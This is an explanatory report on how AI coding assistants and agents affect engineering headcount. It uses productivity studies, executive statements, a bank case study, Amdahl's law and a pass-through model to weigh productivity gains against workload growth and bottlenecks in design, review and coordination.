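# AI coding speedups and the number of software engineers companies employ

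## From a faster task to a staffing decision

Since 2022, software engineers have had AI tools, built on large language models, that do some of the work of designing, writing, checking and maintaining programs. The early tools suggest code while a programmer types, and later ones carry out tasks from a description. Researchers have spent several years measuring how much faster programmers work with these tools. How many programmers a company then needs is a separate question, and much of the dispute over AI and programming jobs comes from confusing the two.

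The simplest way to turn a coding speedup into a staffing estimate is arithmetic. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui et al., 2026) pooled field experiments at three companies and found that developers with an AI tool completed about 26% more tasks. If every engineer completes 1.26 times as much, the same work needs 1/1.26 of the staff, so a team of 100 could shrink to 79, a cut of about 21%. The cut is smaller than the gain because the two percentages have different bases. Doubling each engineer's output, a 100% gain, would halve the team. The 26% estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is 10.3 percentage points, and the resulting 95% confidence interval alone implies a cut of anywhere from about 6% to about 32%.

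Companies make this argument publicly. In its results for the quarter ending February 2026, Oracle (2026) said AI code generation enabled it to "build more software in less time with fewer people".

The 21% follows only if three conditions hold, any of which can fail: the gain extends across the whole job, the workload stays the same, and managers act on the time saved.

Whether the gain covers the whole job depends on what the experimenters counted. Counting completed tasks captures more of an engineer's week than timing a single exercise, but it still leaves out a good deal of work, such as deciding what to build, reading colleagues' code, sitting in meetings and tracing faults in live systems. An engineer who finishes 26% more coding tasks has not necessarily done 26% more of this other work. And if the extra code gives colleagues more to check, the time they spend checking it offsets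 some of the gain.

The oddest of these assumptions is that the workload is fixed. Oracle itself does not assume this, since its statement refers to "more software" and goes on to describe more applications for more industries at a lower cost. Its research and development expense for the quarter was 7% higher than a year before, but that figure covers more than engineers' pay, so it is weak evidence about staffing either way.

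A manager whose team has a fifth of its time freed up can let people go, leave vacancies open, clear a backlog, or lose the time in reorganisation. Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), a guide for technology executives, recommends putting the recovered capacity into new features and likens it to "free headcount". Google sells AI tools, and the guide offers advice rather than evidence of what firms did. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* found that Danish employers absorbed AI chatbots by reorganising tasks. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, it ruled out any effect on earnings or recorded hours larger than 2%. The data cover many occupations, so programmers could still be an exception. The economists Raymond and Dillon (2026) point out in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* that hiring decisions look forward, so a firm may make the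 mistake of shrinking a team because of gains it only expects.

### How a change reaches users

Suppose an online shop's customers want to split a payment between two cards. Someone describes the request in an issue, an entry in a shared task list on a platform such as GitHub, where engineers discuss what the feature should do and how it fits the existing system. Once they agree, an engineer takes the issue, opens a separate branch of the codebase to avoid disturbing anyone else's work, and writes the code. The engineer saves the work in commits, which are bundles of related edits that the team can undo.

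When the code seems finished, the engineer opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared codebase. In code review, other engineers read the change and often ask for revisions. Automated tests check that it works with the rest of the code, scanners look for security holes, and someone approves it. The team then merges the change and later packages the merged changes into a release, a numbered version that users can get. Large companies also limit who may modify live systems and keep a log of every change for auditors.

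Writing code is only part of releasing software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, treat the process as a hierarchy in which lines of code make up files, files make up commits, and so on through pull requests and projects to releases. Each step up needs fresh effort for checking, coordination and design, so a speedup in writing code must carry through several stages before users notice it. The share of a speedup that carries over from one stage to a later one is the pass-through, and a stage whose limited capacity holds back everything behind it is a bottleneck. In an example from Google's guide, a developer with an assistant writes code much faster, and the code then piles up waiting for a manual security review.

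### Autocomplete, supervised agents, unsupervised agents

AI tools have entered this process at different points, and Demirer and colleagues sort them into three generations. Autocomplete arrived with GitHub Copilot in June 2022. It suggests the next line or function as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts the suggestion or doesn't. Chat windows inside the code editor followed in 2023, where programmers can ask what a piece of code does or why it fails. In this report, "coding assistant" means autocomplete and chat, tools with which the programmer still does the writing.

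A coding agent carries out a task over many steps. From early 2025, programmers could describe a task, watch an agent move through the codebase, edit several files, run the tests and try again, and approve its changes along the way. In May 2025, GitHub introduced an agent to which programmers can assign an issue. It works on its own on a remote machine and produces a draft pull request for someone to review.

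| Generation | Arrival | Work the tool produces | Work the tool only speeds up | Work that stays with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | June 2022 | None | Writing lines of code | Everything after the code itself |
| Supervised agents | Early 2025 | Code and file edits, which the programmer approves | Commits and pull requests | Assembling projects, releases |
| Unsupervised agents | May 2025 | Code, files, commits and pull requests, mostly subject to review | None | Assembling projects, releases |

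Demirer and colleagues set up their model of software production this way, but in practice the boundary between the two kinds of agent is blurry. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way, depending on how large a task the programmer assigns and how closely they supervise it. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) puts the important break earlier, between code completion and agents of any sort, because an agent can turn a written task description into a complete pull request.

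The 26% figure was measured on autocomplete. A company that buys agents in 2026 and plans its staffing around that figure could be using a number that is much too high or too low. The same caution applies to Raymond and Dillon's hiring data, which run to June 2025 and concern Copilot when its main features were completion and chat.

### Workload, task shares and productivity

Raymond and Dillon tie these quantities together in an accounting identity, an equation that holds by definition and so predicts nothing on its own. Take one group of workers at a firm, say its junior software engineers. Let T be the firm's total volume of software work, counted in tasks. Let m be the share of those tasks that goes to the group, and a the number of tasks that one worker in the group completes in a given period. The labour the firm needs from that group is then

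L = m × T / a

Taking logarithms turns this into a sum, and the effect of an AI tool splits into three parts:

change in ln L = change in ln T + change in ln m − change in ln a

For small changes, a difference in logarithms is close to a percentage change, so growth in labour roughly equals growth in workload, plus growth in the group's share of it, minus growth in productivity. The approximation is less accurate for a change as large as 26%, so it is better to keep the logs. The logarithm of 1.26 is 0.231, and a fall of 0.231 in ln L is a fall of 20.6% in L, which rounds to the earlier 21%. Inferring a 21% fall in labour from a 26% rise in productivity therefore assumes that the workload and the group's share of it don't change.

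The number of engineers a company needs also depends on how its workload changes. Suppose a company has 100 engineers, 50 junior and 50 senior, who each complete 10 tasks a quarter, for a total of 1,000. With the tool, each completes 12.6. If the company still wants 1,000 tasks, it needs 79 engineers. But cheaper development may make it worth taking on projects that the company used to turn down. If its workload grows to 1,260 tasks, it needs 100 engineers, as before, because the workload term (+0.231) cancels the productivity term (−0.231). With 1,100 tasks it would need 87 engineers, and with 1,400 it would need 111.

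The share term can matter even when total headcount doesn't change. Suppose that in the 1,260-task company, senior engineers start using the tool for work they used to give to juniors, and the juniors' share of tasks drops from half to 40%. The company now needs 60 seniors and 40 juniors. It still employs 100 people, but it has 10 fewer junior jobs for graduates looking for their first job.

Productivity also doesn't have to rise. Time engineers spend reviewing and debugging AI-generated code lowers a, and Raymond and Dillon acknowledge that the net effect could be negative.

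Researchers usually see only L, because employment records give the number of workers in each group but not workload, task shares or true productivity. If L doesn't change, the tool may be useless, or it may be excellent but used at a firm with a long backlog of things to build. Comparing juniors with seniors inside one firm helps somewhat, because both groups face the same T, which cancels out, but the result still mixes task shares with productivity.

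### Hiring and headcount

The identity gives the labour a firm needs, but the number of people it employs can take years to catch up. This month's headcount is last month's plus hires minus departures, and departures include resignations, retirements and layoffs. A firm that wants fewer engineers can increase departures or reduce hiring.

The average firm in Raymond and Dillon's data employs 823 technical workers and hires 17.7 a month, or about a quarter of its technical workforce every year. They estimate that this hiring is 7.6% lower a year after a firm's scheduled chance to buy Copilot. For the average firm, a reduction of that size means 1.35 fewer hires a month, or 16 over a year. Its technical headcount would be about 2% lower after twelve months than it would otherwise have been, and roughly 3.5% lower after two years. A 2% gap is hard to tell from zero in data of this kind.

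At the same firm, a 21% cut would be 170 jobs. If the firm made 1.35 fewer hires a month and people kept leaving at the old pace, the cut would take more than ten years. It would take about nineteen months if the firm halved its hiring, and under ten months if it stopped hiring altogether.

So a company can shrink a great deal without laying anyone off if it is willing to wait. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, think this is more likely than layoffs. Layoffs require severance pay, hurt morale, risk having to rehire, and lose the tacit knowledge that lets workers use AI well, while natural turnover can achieve the same reduction in a few years. The people harmed are then those who never got an offer, and they don't appear in layoff announcements.

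Hiring and headcount can move in opposite directions at the same firms. In Raymond and Dillon's sample, the companies that eventually bought Copilot had hired heavily in 2021. After 2022 their hiring fell further than other firms' did, but their technical headcount stayed relatively higher because the people hired during the boom were still there. The boom explains much of both patterns, so looking at hiring or headcount alone could lead someone to the wrong conclusion about whether AI destroys or creates programming jobs.

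People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what it means for staffing, mostly because they expect different terms of the identity to dominate. Those who foresee smaller teams expect productivity to dominate. Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, wrote in a shareholder letter reported by Kurtenbach (2026), "A significantly smaller team, using the tools we're building, can do more." Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI has sped up only the middle of the job, and that deciding what to build and taking responsibility for what ships will keep the overall gain modest however good the models get. Others expect cheaper software to increase the engineering workload, which is in line with Bessen's *AI and Jobs*. It attributes the long rise of employment in textiles, steel and cars to demand that at first grew faster than prices fell, and the later decline to demand that no longer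 did.

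## The case that faster coding means fewer engineers

Executives who expect smaller engineering teams rarely make the whole argument in one place, but their public statements contain most of it. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, published in February 2026, Jack Dorsey claimed that a much smaller team can do more and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. A month earlier, on Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that "a single very talented person" could now finish projects that used to need big teams. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, went furthest, telling the podcaster Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that demand for software engineers would eventually fall by 90%.

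All three had an interest in promoting AI, though their reasoning could still be right. Amodei's company sells coding agents, Zuckerberg was defending heavy spending on AI, and Dorsey was explaining to shareholders why Block was cutting over 4,000 jobs.

### The same plan, a smaller payroll

Suppose an insurer already knows what software it needs this year. It has to keep its claims system running, make the changes regulators require and ship a dozen features its sales staff have promised. If AI lets the engineers finish in four-fifths of the time, the insurer has no work for them in the remaining fifth. It could ask for more features, but each one also needs design, support and marketing, and customers may not pay extra. The workload T stays the same while productivity a rises, so the labour L it needs falls.

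Amodei has described this as a choice that managers make. At a press event in May 2026, he said companies could do "the same thing with less resources", which leads to layoffs, or do more with the resources they have, "but that requires creativity" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). The need for creativity suggests why the fixed workload might be the usual case. A manager can calculate the savings from a smaller team, but the return on extra software depends on someone having an idea that customers want.

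Block narrowed its plan. Dorsey promised "extreme focus" and named four things the company would build. A company that shortens its list of projects while its engineers get faster is deliberately limiting T.

Block's productivity figure doesn't justify a cut of that size, though. Finance chief Amrita Ahuja said on Block's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* that each engineer was shipping over 40% more production code than in September. If the workload is fixed, a 40% gain implies about 29% fewer engineers. Block was cutting its whole workforce by more than 40%, so the remaining staff would each have to produce about two-thirds more to match the old output. Part of the gap may be a bet on future tools, since Dorsey wrote that they were improving faster every week. Another part had nothing to do with AI, since Dorsey conceded that some of the cuts reflected overhiring (Fortune, 2026).

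The gap between reported productivity gains and planned cuts was wider at Meta. Its finance chief, Susan Li, said on the January call that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of coding agents, and that the heaviest users' output had risen 80% in a year. According to Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, Meta's leaders were planning that same month to shrink many teams by 60%, assuming that AI would let the smaller teams work as well as before. Each remaining person would have to do 2.5 times as much to match the team's earlier output, compared with the average increase of 1.3 times that Li reported. Meta later dropped most of the plan.

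### Seniors keeping the work they used to delegate

A senior engineer who delegates a small task has to describe it and then check the result. Suppose each step takes an hour, and the code takes a junior two days to write or an agent half an hour. The senior spends two hours either way, so using the agent saves the company sixteen hours of junior time. Even if the agent's code is worse and takes three hours to check, the company saves those sixteen hours by using two more hours of senior time. On this argument, the juniors' share of the work, m in the identity, shrinks before total headcount does.

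Experienced programmers report large gains. Simon Willison, a well-known developer of open-source tools, told Michigan Public (2025) that programmers who can work without AI are two to five times as productive with it on certain tasks. This is one expert's judgement, and the field experiments behind the 26% figure found larger gains for less experienced developers.

However, those experiments tested autocomplete, which helps most when a programmer doesn't know what to write next. It is plausible that when an agent writes all the code, the scarce skill is judging whether the code is right, and that senior engineers have more of it, but data on autocomplete can't confirm this.

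Managers may cut junior hiring now despite the usual objection that a company without juniors will eventually run out of seniors. That will happen if every company cuts junior hiring, but any single company can hope to hire seniors who trained elsewhere.

### Handing over whole tasks

A coding assistant can save at most the time an engineer spends writing code. An agent frees the engineer until its pull request is ready, and the engineer can run several agents at once. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, posted in January 2026 that Claude had written all 49 pull requests he had shipped in two days. No engineer with autocomplete works at anything like that rate, though a count of pull requests from the tool's own creator gives little indication of how large the changes were or how carefully anyone checked them.

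Amodei thinks people misread the earlier prediction that AI would write 90% of code as a prediction that 90% of engineers would lose their jobs. In the interview with Patel, Amodei separated the two by laying out a series of stages:

- Models write 90% of the lines of code, then all of them.
- Models do 90% of engineers' tasks from start to finish, including setting up systems, testing features and writing memos, and then do all of today's tasks.
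- Demand for engineers falls by 90%.

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei estimated that models were six to twelve months from being able to do "most, maybe all" of engineers' present work, which would mean January 2027 at the latest (Small, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers*). He later said that even when models can do all of today's tasks, engineers are not necessarily out of work, because they can take on new, higher-level tasks.

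The first stages depend on what AI can do, but the last also depends on demand for software. An engineer who does only 10% of each task can complete ten times as many, so demand for engineers falls by 90% only if the workload stays fixed. Amodei described a different outcome at the May event, in which the remaining 10% of the job "kind of expands to be 100%" of what people do. Someone could therefore accept all of Amodei's forecasts about AI and still reject the forecast about jobs.

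### Fewer people to keep in step

People who doubt that AI will shrink teams often point to meetings, reviews and other coordination, which AI coding tools don't speed up. Advocates of small teams reply that much of this work exists only because the team is large. Their reasoning goes back to *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975), a classic book on managing software projects. Brooks pointed out that if everyone's part of a job has to fit everyone else's, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs that must keep in touch. Cutting a team from ten people to six therefore removes 40% of the people but two-thirds of the pairs, which fall from 45 to 15.

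How much that helps depends on how long each pair spends coordinating. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and spends the same number of hours on each colleague. The table shows how many hours each person has left for other work, and how much more the team of six must get done in each of those hours to match the team of ten.

| Hours a week per colleague | Hours left, ten people | Hours left, six people | Extra output per hour the six need |
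|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 240 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 355 | 225 | 58% |
| 1 | 310 | 210 | 48% |
| 2 | 220 | 180 | 22% |

AI still has to supply most of the difference when coordination is light, but a modest coding gain is enough when it is heavy. The last row is extreme, since each of the ten people would spend 18 hours a week coordinating, but some engineers in large organisations would recognise it. The formula also gives the maximum number of pairs, and far fewer pairs need to talk if a team divides its software into well-separated parts.

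Brooks instead concluded from the arithmetic that adding staff to a late project makes it later, because new people need training and create more pairs who must communicate. He did see the appeal of a small team, and proposed that if a project of 200 people has 25 managers who are also its best programmers, it should "fire the 175 troops" and put the managers back to programming. But he argued that a small team is too slow for really big systems. IBM's OS/360 operating system took around 5,000 person-years. Brooks estimated that even if ten people were each seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, and gained another factor of seven from lighter communication, they would have needed about ten years, and the product might have been obsolete by then.

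AI is supposed to remove that delay. Agents add labour without adding people to coordinate with, so a small team could in theory still spend little time on coordination and finish on time. IBM built OS/360 in roughly four years, so Brooks's ten-person team would need a further productivity gain of about 2.5 times to match that.

Brooks also described Harlan Mills's way of organising such a team. A "surgeon" designs and writes the program, and nine others support the surgeon, including a tester, a toolsmith and an expert on the programming language. Agents could now fill several of those roles. But someone has to instruct each agent and check its work, and Brooks's formula doesn't count that time. Five agents that never talk to each other create only five links, but one person has to handle all five.

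In *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, Dorsey and Botha extend the argument from teams to whole companies. They published the essay weeks after the cuts at Block, as Munis (2026) noted, and Botha is an adviser at the investment firm Sequoia. They argue that companies have layers of managers to pass information up and down, because one person can lead only about three to eight others. Block works remotely, so its decisions, plans and code are already recorded. AI could use these records to keep a running picture of what people are building and what is holding them up, and employees could consult it without asking a manager.

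Dorsey and Botha want to replace managers with "player-coaches" who still write code, much as Brooks suggested putting managers back to programming. They also say that Block is at an early stage and that parts of the system will probably break before they work. They argue mostly against middle managers, and their plan would raise the share of employees who write code.

Coordination gives a company a reason to have smaller teams, which it can do without employing fewer engineers. Splitting ten engineers into two teams of five cuts the number of pairs within teams from 45 to 20. The two teams still have to coordinate with each other, but that may take little effort if their work is separate enough.

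### One engineer in place of a squad

The most detailed evidence that a tiny team can replace an ordinary one comes from Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank. In *One Developer Is All You Need*, Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues (2026) followed one senior engineer who built a digital signature platform there in August and September 2025. The bank had planned the project for a team of four over six three-week sprints. The software had to connect to older systems, some with undocumented behaviour, and meet financial regulations.

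The engineer worked with four agents. One turned business goals into requirements, another read the project's nine code repositories and drafted specifications, and two wrote code. The engineer closely supervised the coding agent that wrote the business rules and let the second coding agent work alone on routine parts such as infrastructure. Before code went live, it had to pass security scans and automated tests that covered at least 90% of it, and a person made the final checks.

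The engineer delivered all five features in three sprints and accepted 90% of the AI-written code at first review without structural changes. The final checks turned up one defect, and none appeared after release. Staffing cost R$60,000 against an original project cost of R$492,000, and the AI tools added at most R$7,000.

The 50% saving in calendar time that Vilas Boas and colleagues report is measured against a six-sprint plan, which slightly overstates the result. The same squad had historically delivered four to five features every four sprints, so the five features would have taken it four to five sprints. Compared with that, the single engineer saved 25% to 40% of the calendar time. The labour saving is still very large, at nine engineer-weeks instead of 48 to 60.

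The paper also reports that effort fell from 8.93 to 2.2 hours per unit of complexity, but the 2.2 figure can't be right. The researchers call the drop a 51% reduction, though it works out at 75%. At 2.2 hours each, the project's 890 units would have taken one person 1,958 hours, and nine weeks contain only 1,512 hours, nights included. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.46 hours per unit, which fits a normal working week.

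Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute much of the saved time to fewer handoffs rather than faster coding. Questions that would have waited days for a meeting with security or testing specialists took minutes when the engineer could ask an agent. This is the extreme case of the coordination argument, since a team of four has six pairs of people who may need to coordinate, all of which disappear when one person does the work. But work took 15 to 20 days to get through the process because it had to wait for test windows and for sign-off from people outside the squad. The bank still needed those people, but the reported cost covers only direct staffing and an estimate for tools.

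This was one project, with no parallel team for comparison. The engineer, who was also one of the paper's authors, had eight years' experience, four of them at the bank. The study also doesn't separate the effect of the agents from the effect of cutting the team. Two engineers with the same agents might have finished sooner or slowed each other down.

The researchers don't recommend squads of one, because the project stalls if that person leaves. They suggest two engineers and a part-time product strategist, which is still only about half the usual squad. They expect extra people to add little when the work is well specified and the lead engineer knows the field, since agents then do what a junior teammate would have done. They would keep a larger team in unfamiliar fields or on systems where a mistake would do wide damage. They also call their figures a lower bound, because the models of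 late 2025 were worse than later ones at planning changes across several repositories.

### What the view predicts

If these arguments hold, companies that adopt coding agents should end up with fewer engineers, or at least hire fewer, than similar companies that don't. Junior hiring should fall first. The adopters should also ship about as much software as before, since a company that loses a fifth of its engineers and ships a fifth less software has simply become smaller. The comparison matters because hiring was falling after the 2021 boom anyway.

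When Block announced the cuts, it forecast that gross profit would grow 18% in 2026, to $12.2 billion. Gross profit would be slow to reflect any decline in engineering, because people keep making payments and taking out loans for some time after a company stops improving its apps. Dorsey's prediction about other companies can be checked sooner, since he expected most of them to make similar changes by February 2027.

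## The case that design, review and coordination limit the effect

Dorsey's forecast assumes that an engineer who writes code faster does the whole job faster. Many people who doubt the forecast accept the coding speedups but argue that writing code was never the bottleneck in software development. Narayanan and Kapoor make this case most fully in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*.

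### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into three layers. Deciding means framing the problem, specifying what the software must do and planning the work. Executing means designing and writing the software. Delivering means testing, verifying, integrating and maintaining it. They argue that AI has greatly reduced the work of executing but barely changed the other two layers.

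Engineers move between the layers many times in a project. For example, if a shop lets customers split a payment between two cards, someone has to decide which card gets the refund when a customer returns half an order. Someone also has to make sure that nobody pays twice, and take responsibility if somebody does. An agent might write the code in minutes, but it won't find the shop's refund policy in the codebase if nobody has decided on one.

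Surveys show that meetings and debugging take up a lot of engineers' time, but not why AI couldn't do that work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore used engineers' own accounts of what is hard to automate, and identified three bottlenecks: specifying what to build, verifying the result and being accountable for it, and the deep understanding of the code and the business that the other two require.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect these bottlenecks to outlast improvements in AI. Once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can use it for that decision, so companies have to compete on harder ones. Liability law and industry regulation already hold people responsible for what is delivered, and Narayanan and Kapoor want society to keep it that way. This last point is partly a recommendation, and a company whose customers tolerate occasional faults may choose to check less. The engineers who describe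 these bottlenecks also have safer jobs if the bottlenecks are real. They may well be right, but their interest in the outcome is a reason to look for measurements.

The underlying idea is forty years old. Brooks's essay "No Silver Bullet" divides the difficulty of software into essential and accidental. Essential difficulty lies in specifying correct behaviour, such as the rule for splitting a refund, and remains whatever the tools. Accidental difficulty comes from the limits of current technology, such as having to remember how a given language rounds half a cent, and better tools can remove it. Brooks considered several such technologies, including AI, and concluded that none would raise productivity tenfold.

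Removing accidental work would raise productivity tenfold only if that work took up at least nine-tenths of all effort. But if accidental work were half of the total, removing it would still double productivity, and a company with a fixed workload could halve its engineering staff. So Brooks's argument counts against Amodei's forecast of a 90% fall in demand for engineers, but it is compatible with very large cuts in engineering staff.

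### How much of the week goes into code

No survey divides developers' hours into essential and accidental work, so researchers have instead measured the share of working time spent writing code. This is a rough substitute, because some coding involves hard decisions and some meetings waste time. Meyer, Barr and colleagues collected 5,971 responses from Microsoft developers for *Today was a Good Day* and reviewed earlier studies, in which coding took between 9% and 61% of developers' time.

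Much of that range comes from what researchers count as coding. For *Time Warp* (2025), Kumar, Goel and colleagues asked 484 Microsoft developers in June and July 2024 how many hours they had spent on each of sixteen activities in the previous five working days. Coding took about 11% of the week, slightly less than meetings and other communication at 12%. Debugging took 9%, designing new systems 6% and code review 5%. But the survey defined coding as writing new features, with separate categories for debugging, writing tests and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does). Counting all of these as coding would give a much higher figure.

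For *The Work Life of Developers* (2018), Meyer, Barton and colleagues used software that logged the active program every ten seconds on the computers of 20 developers at four companies. They counted reading and navigating code as coding, along with editing it. Coding took 21% of the developers' time and email took 14.5%. Understanding code can take even more of the week. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a field study that covered 78 professional developers over 3,148 working hours. The developers spent about 58% of their time working out what programs do. A tool that only speeds up typing won't shorten that work, though an agent may speed up some of it.

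Estimates of how developers spend their time also depend on the method. Self-reports rely on memory, and only 8% of the developers whom Kumar and colleagues invited completed the survey, which ran during a company-wide push on security. Logs have gaps too. Meyer and colleagues couldn't classify the 12% of time that developers spent on remote desktops, some of which was probably coding. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026), 21 developers at the software company SAP estimated that they spent an average of 29% of their time writing code and 17% in meetings.

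Vendors have published figures across much of the same range. Amazon's cloud division reported that developers spend "just one hour per day" on coding (Lake, 2024, *Amazon says developers spend 'just one hour per day' on actual coding*). That is about 12% of an eight-hour day. ITC.ua (2025) points out that Amazon gave no evidence for the figure and was advertising its own AI agent at the time. ITC.ua also reports that the research firm IDC put application development at 16% of developers' time in 2024. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, found that developers spend 39% of their time writing new code or improving existing code.

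The share of time spent coding also differs from one person, company and week to the next. Among the developers Meyer and colleagues monitored, two who worked at the same firm averaged less than a minute a day on email, while the others averaged 74 minutes. According to DX, a company that measures developer productivity, days at Microsoft fell into six types, including coding days and days dominated by bug fixing, testing or meetings. A company would do better to measure its own coding share than to use a published average.

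Most of these figures come from before coding agents were common. This helps in estimating what AI can save, because the calculation needs the share of time engineers spent coding before they had the tool. A company whose engineers have used AI for years may have already made part of that saving.

### The ceiling on time saved

Let c be the coding share and s the factor by which AI speeds up coding. If everything else takes as long as before, the time needed for a given amount of software, as a fraction of the old time, is

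(1 − c) + c / s

If coding takes 30% of the total time and becomes twice as fast, the total falls to 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85 of the original, a saving of 15%. If coding took no time at all, the saving would be 30%. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who used similar reasoning about the limits of parallel computing.

| Coding share | Time saved if coding is twice as fast | Time saved if coding is instant | Most output per engineer, relative to before |
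|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 4.5% | 9% | 1.10 times |
| 30% | 15% | 30% | 1.43 times |
| 61% | 30.5% | 61% | 2.56 times |

The disagreement over the coding share therefore matters more than the one over how good the models are. If coding is 9% of engineers' work, even a perfect coding agent would do little for a company, but if it is 61%, the agent would let each engineer do the work of two and a half.

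The field experiments on autocomplete provide a check on the low estimates of the share of engineers' time spent coding. Their 26% gain in completed tasks amounts to about 21% less time per task. If coding took up 20% or less of engineers' time, faster coding alone couldn't save that much, however fast it became. At 30%, coding would have to be about 3.2 times as fast, which is a large speedup for autocomplete.

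So either coding was a large share of the work at those companies, or something else also happened. The experimenters counted programming tasks, and developers may have spent more of their week on them. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) mentions an earlier study in which access to GitHub Copilot shifted developers' effort towards coding and away from project management.

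The weakest assumption in the calculation is that AI doesn't speed up the rest of the job. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, analysed a survey of employees at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. In 89% of technical staff's evaluations of a coding agent, the respondent had used it that week for something besides writing code, such as analysis, research or planning. The survey doesn't show how much time this saved, but any saving would raise the ceiling above the coding share. The single engineer at Itaú, whose agents did more than write code, well exceeded the ceiling for a 30% coding share.

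### What passes through to the next stage

Amdahl's law treats engineers' time as one pool, so an hour saved on coding can go into review. Demirer and colleagues ask a narrower question. If one stage of production delivers more, and people put the same effort into the next stage as before, how much does the output of that next stage rise? Their formula for the pass-through is

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

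Here A is the factor by which the earlier stage's output grows, and θ measures how heavily the next stage relies on that output. At θ = 0.5, a 1% rise in code raises the next stage's output by about 0.5%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort in checking and integrating it. Plentiful code can largely replace that effort when σ is above 1, but when σ is below 1 the two are complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

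This illustration assumes θ = 0.5 and uses σ = 0.25, which Demirer and colleagues estimate from developers' activity on GitHub. Then ρ is −3. If code rises 2.8-fold, A^ρ is 2.8 to the power of −3, or about 0.046. Half of that plus 0.5 is 0.523, and raising 0.523 to the power of −1/3 gives 1.24, a 24% increase in output. If code is unlimited, the first term drops to zero and the answer is 0.5 to the power of −1/3, or 1.26. (The match with the 26% from the field experiments is a coincidence.) After a 2.8-fold rise in code, a much better coding tool would therefore add at most about two percentage points.

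The result depends heavily on σ, as the table shows for θ = 0.5.

| σ | Output when code rises 2.8-fold | Output when code is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.47 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.67 | Unlimited |
| 2 | 1.79 | Unlimited |

A 2.8-fold rise in code produces a fairly similar gain whether σ is 0.5 or 2. In the long run, however, the gain from better coding has a ceiling when σ is below 1 but not when it is 1 or higher.

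Software passes through several stages before release, and part of the gain is lost at each one. If the next stage has the same θ and σ, a 24% gain shrinks to under 10%, and one stage later to about 4%. Most of the loss occurs at the first stage after the speedup. Because the losses accumulate, where a tool enters the process matters as much as how good it is. Autocomplete speeds up writing lines of code, which in this model is five stages away from a release. An agent that produces finished pull requests is two stages away, so a smaller improvement there can do more for users.

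Demirer and colleagues call holding human effort fixed at the later stages a significant simplification, and here it makes the estimated gain too low. With σ at zero, the formula gives no gain from faster coding. Amdahl's law, at a coding share of 30%, gives up to 43% more output from the same staff, because engineers spend the time they save on reviewing and specifying. Real companies probably fall between the two, since people can move only some of their hours to other work. A front-end developer, for example, may not be able to review a change to the payments system.

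### A bottleneck still leaves room for cuts

All of this limits how much more software a company can produce with the same engineers. Whether it protects their jobs is another matter.

The company in the earlier example has 100 engineers and a coding share of 30%. If it wants only as much software as last year, it needs 85 engineers when coding takes half the time and 70 when coding takes no time. Design and review are still bottlenecks in both cases, but they don't constrain a company that doesn't want to raise its output. The sandwich argument alone is therefore consistent with cutting engineers by up to the coding share.

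The pass-through formula leads to the same conclusion. If unlimited code lets the later stage produce 1.26 times as much with the same human effort, it can also produce the original amount with about 21% less effort.

The ceiling is a stronger argument against very large cuts. For a company to shrink a team by 60% and keep its output through faster coding alone, coding would have to take up at least 60% of the team's time. Even at 60%, the top of the published range, writing code would have to take no time. Meta's abandoned plan for many of its teams could have worked only if AI also took over much of the deciding and delivering, or if the teams did less.

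Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about jobs partly because design, review and coordination limit the effect of faster coding. They also expect cheaper software to raise demand, which would increase the workload. If the workload stayed fixed, the bottlenecks would make layoffs smaller but wouldn't prevent them.

Companies also have difficulty cutting staff in proportion to the hours saved. The same engineers do the coding, specifying and reviewing, so a company that dismisses 30 of its 100 engineers also loses 30% of its reviewers. The remaining 70 have to make up the lost reviewing in the hours they used to spend writing code. On a team of six, a 15% saving amounts to nine-tenths of one job, spread across six people's weeks. A manager who cuts one job to capture that saving has to divide that person's systems among five colleagues who may not know them.

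### Where the saved hours go

AI may save engineers little time overall if working with it creates new tasks. Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 answered both times. In the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code when using AI. Of six tasks, review was the only one on which participants spent more time on average. Vella and Blincoe argue that the time saved on coding goes to directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes, which they propose calling "supervisory engineering work". They consider this broader than extra code review because much of it happens before and while the code is written.

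Time spent on review rose only slightly, averaging 3.15 on a scale where 3 meant "about the same" and 5 "much more", while time spent writing code averaged 1.93. These averages suggest a net saving, though they leave out some of the new work because the survey had no category for writing prompts or steering a tool. Participants also judged their own time, and 41% of those in the first survey lived in New Zealand. GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT were the most common tools, so the results are more informative about assistants than about agents.

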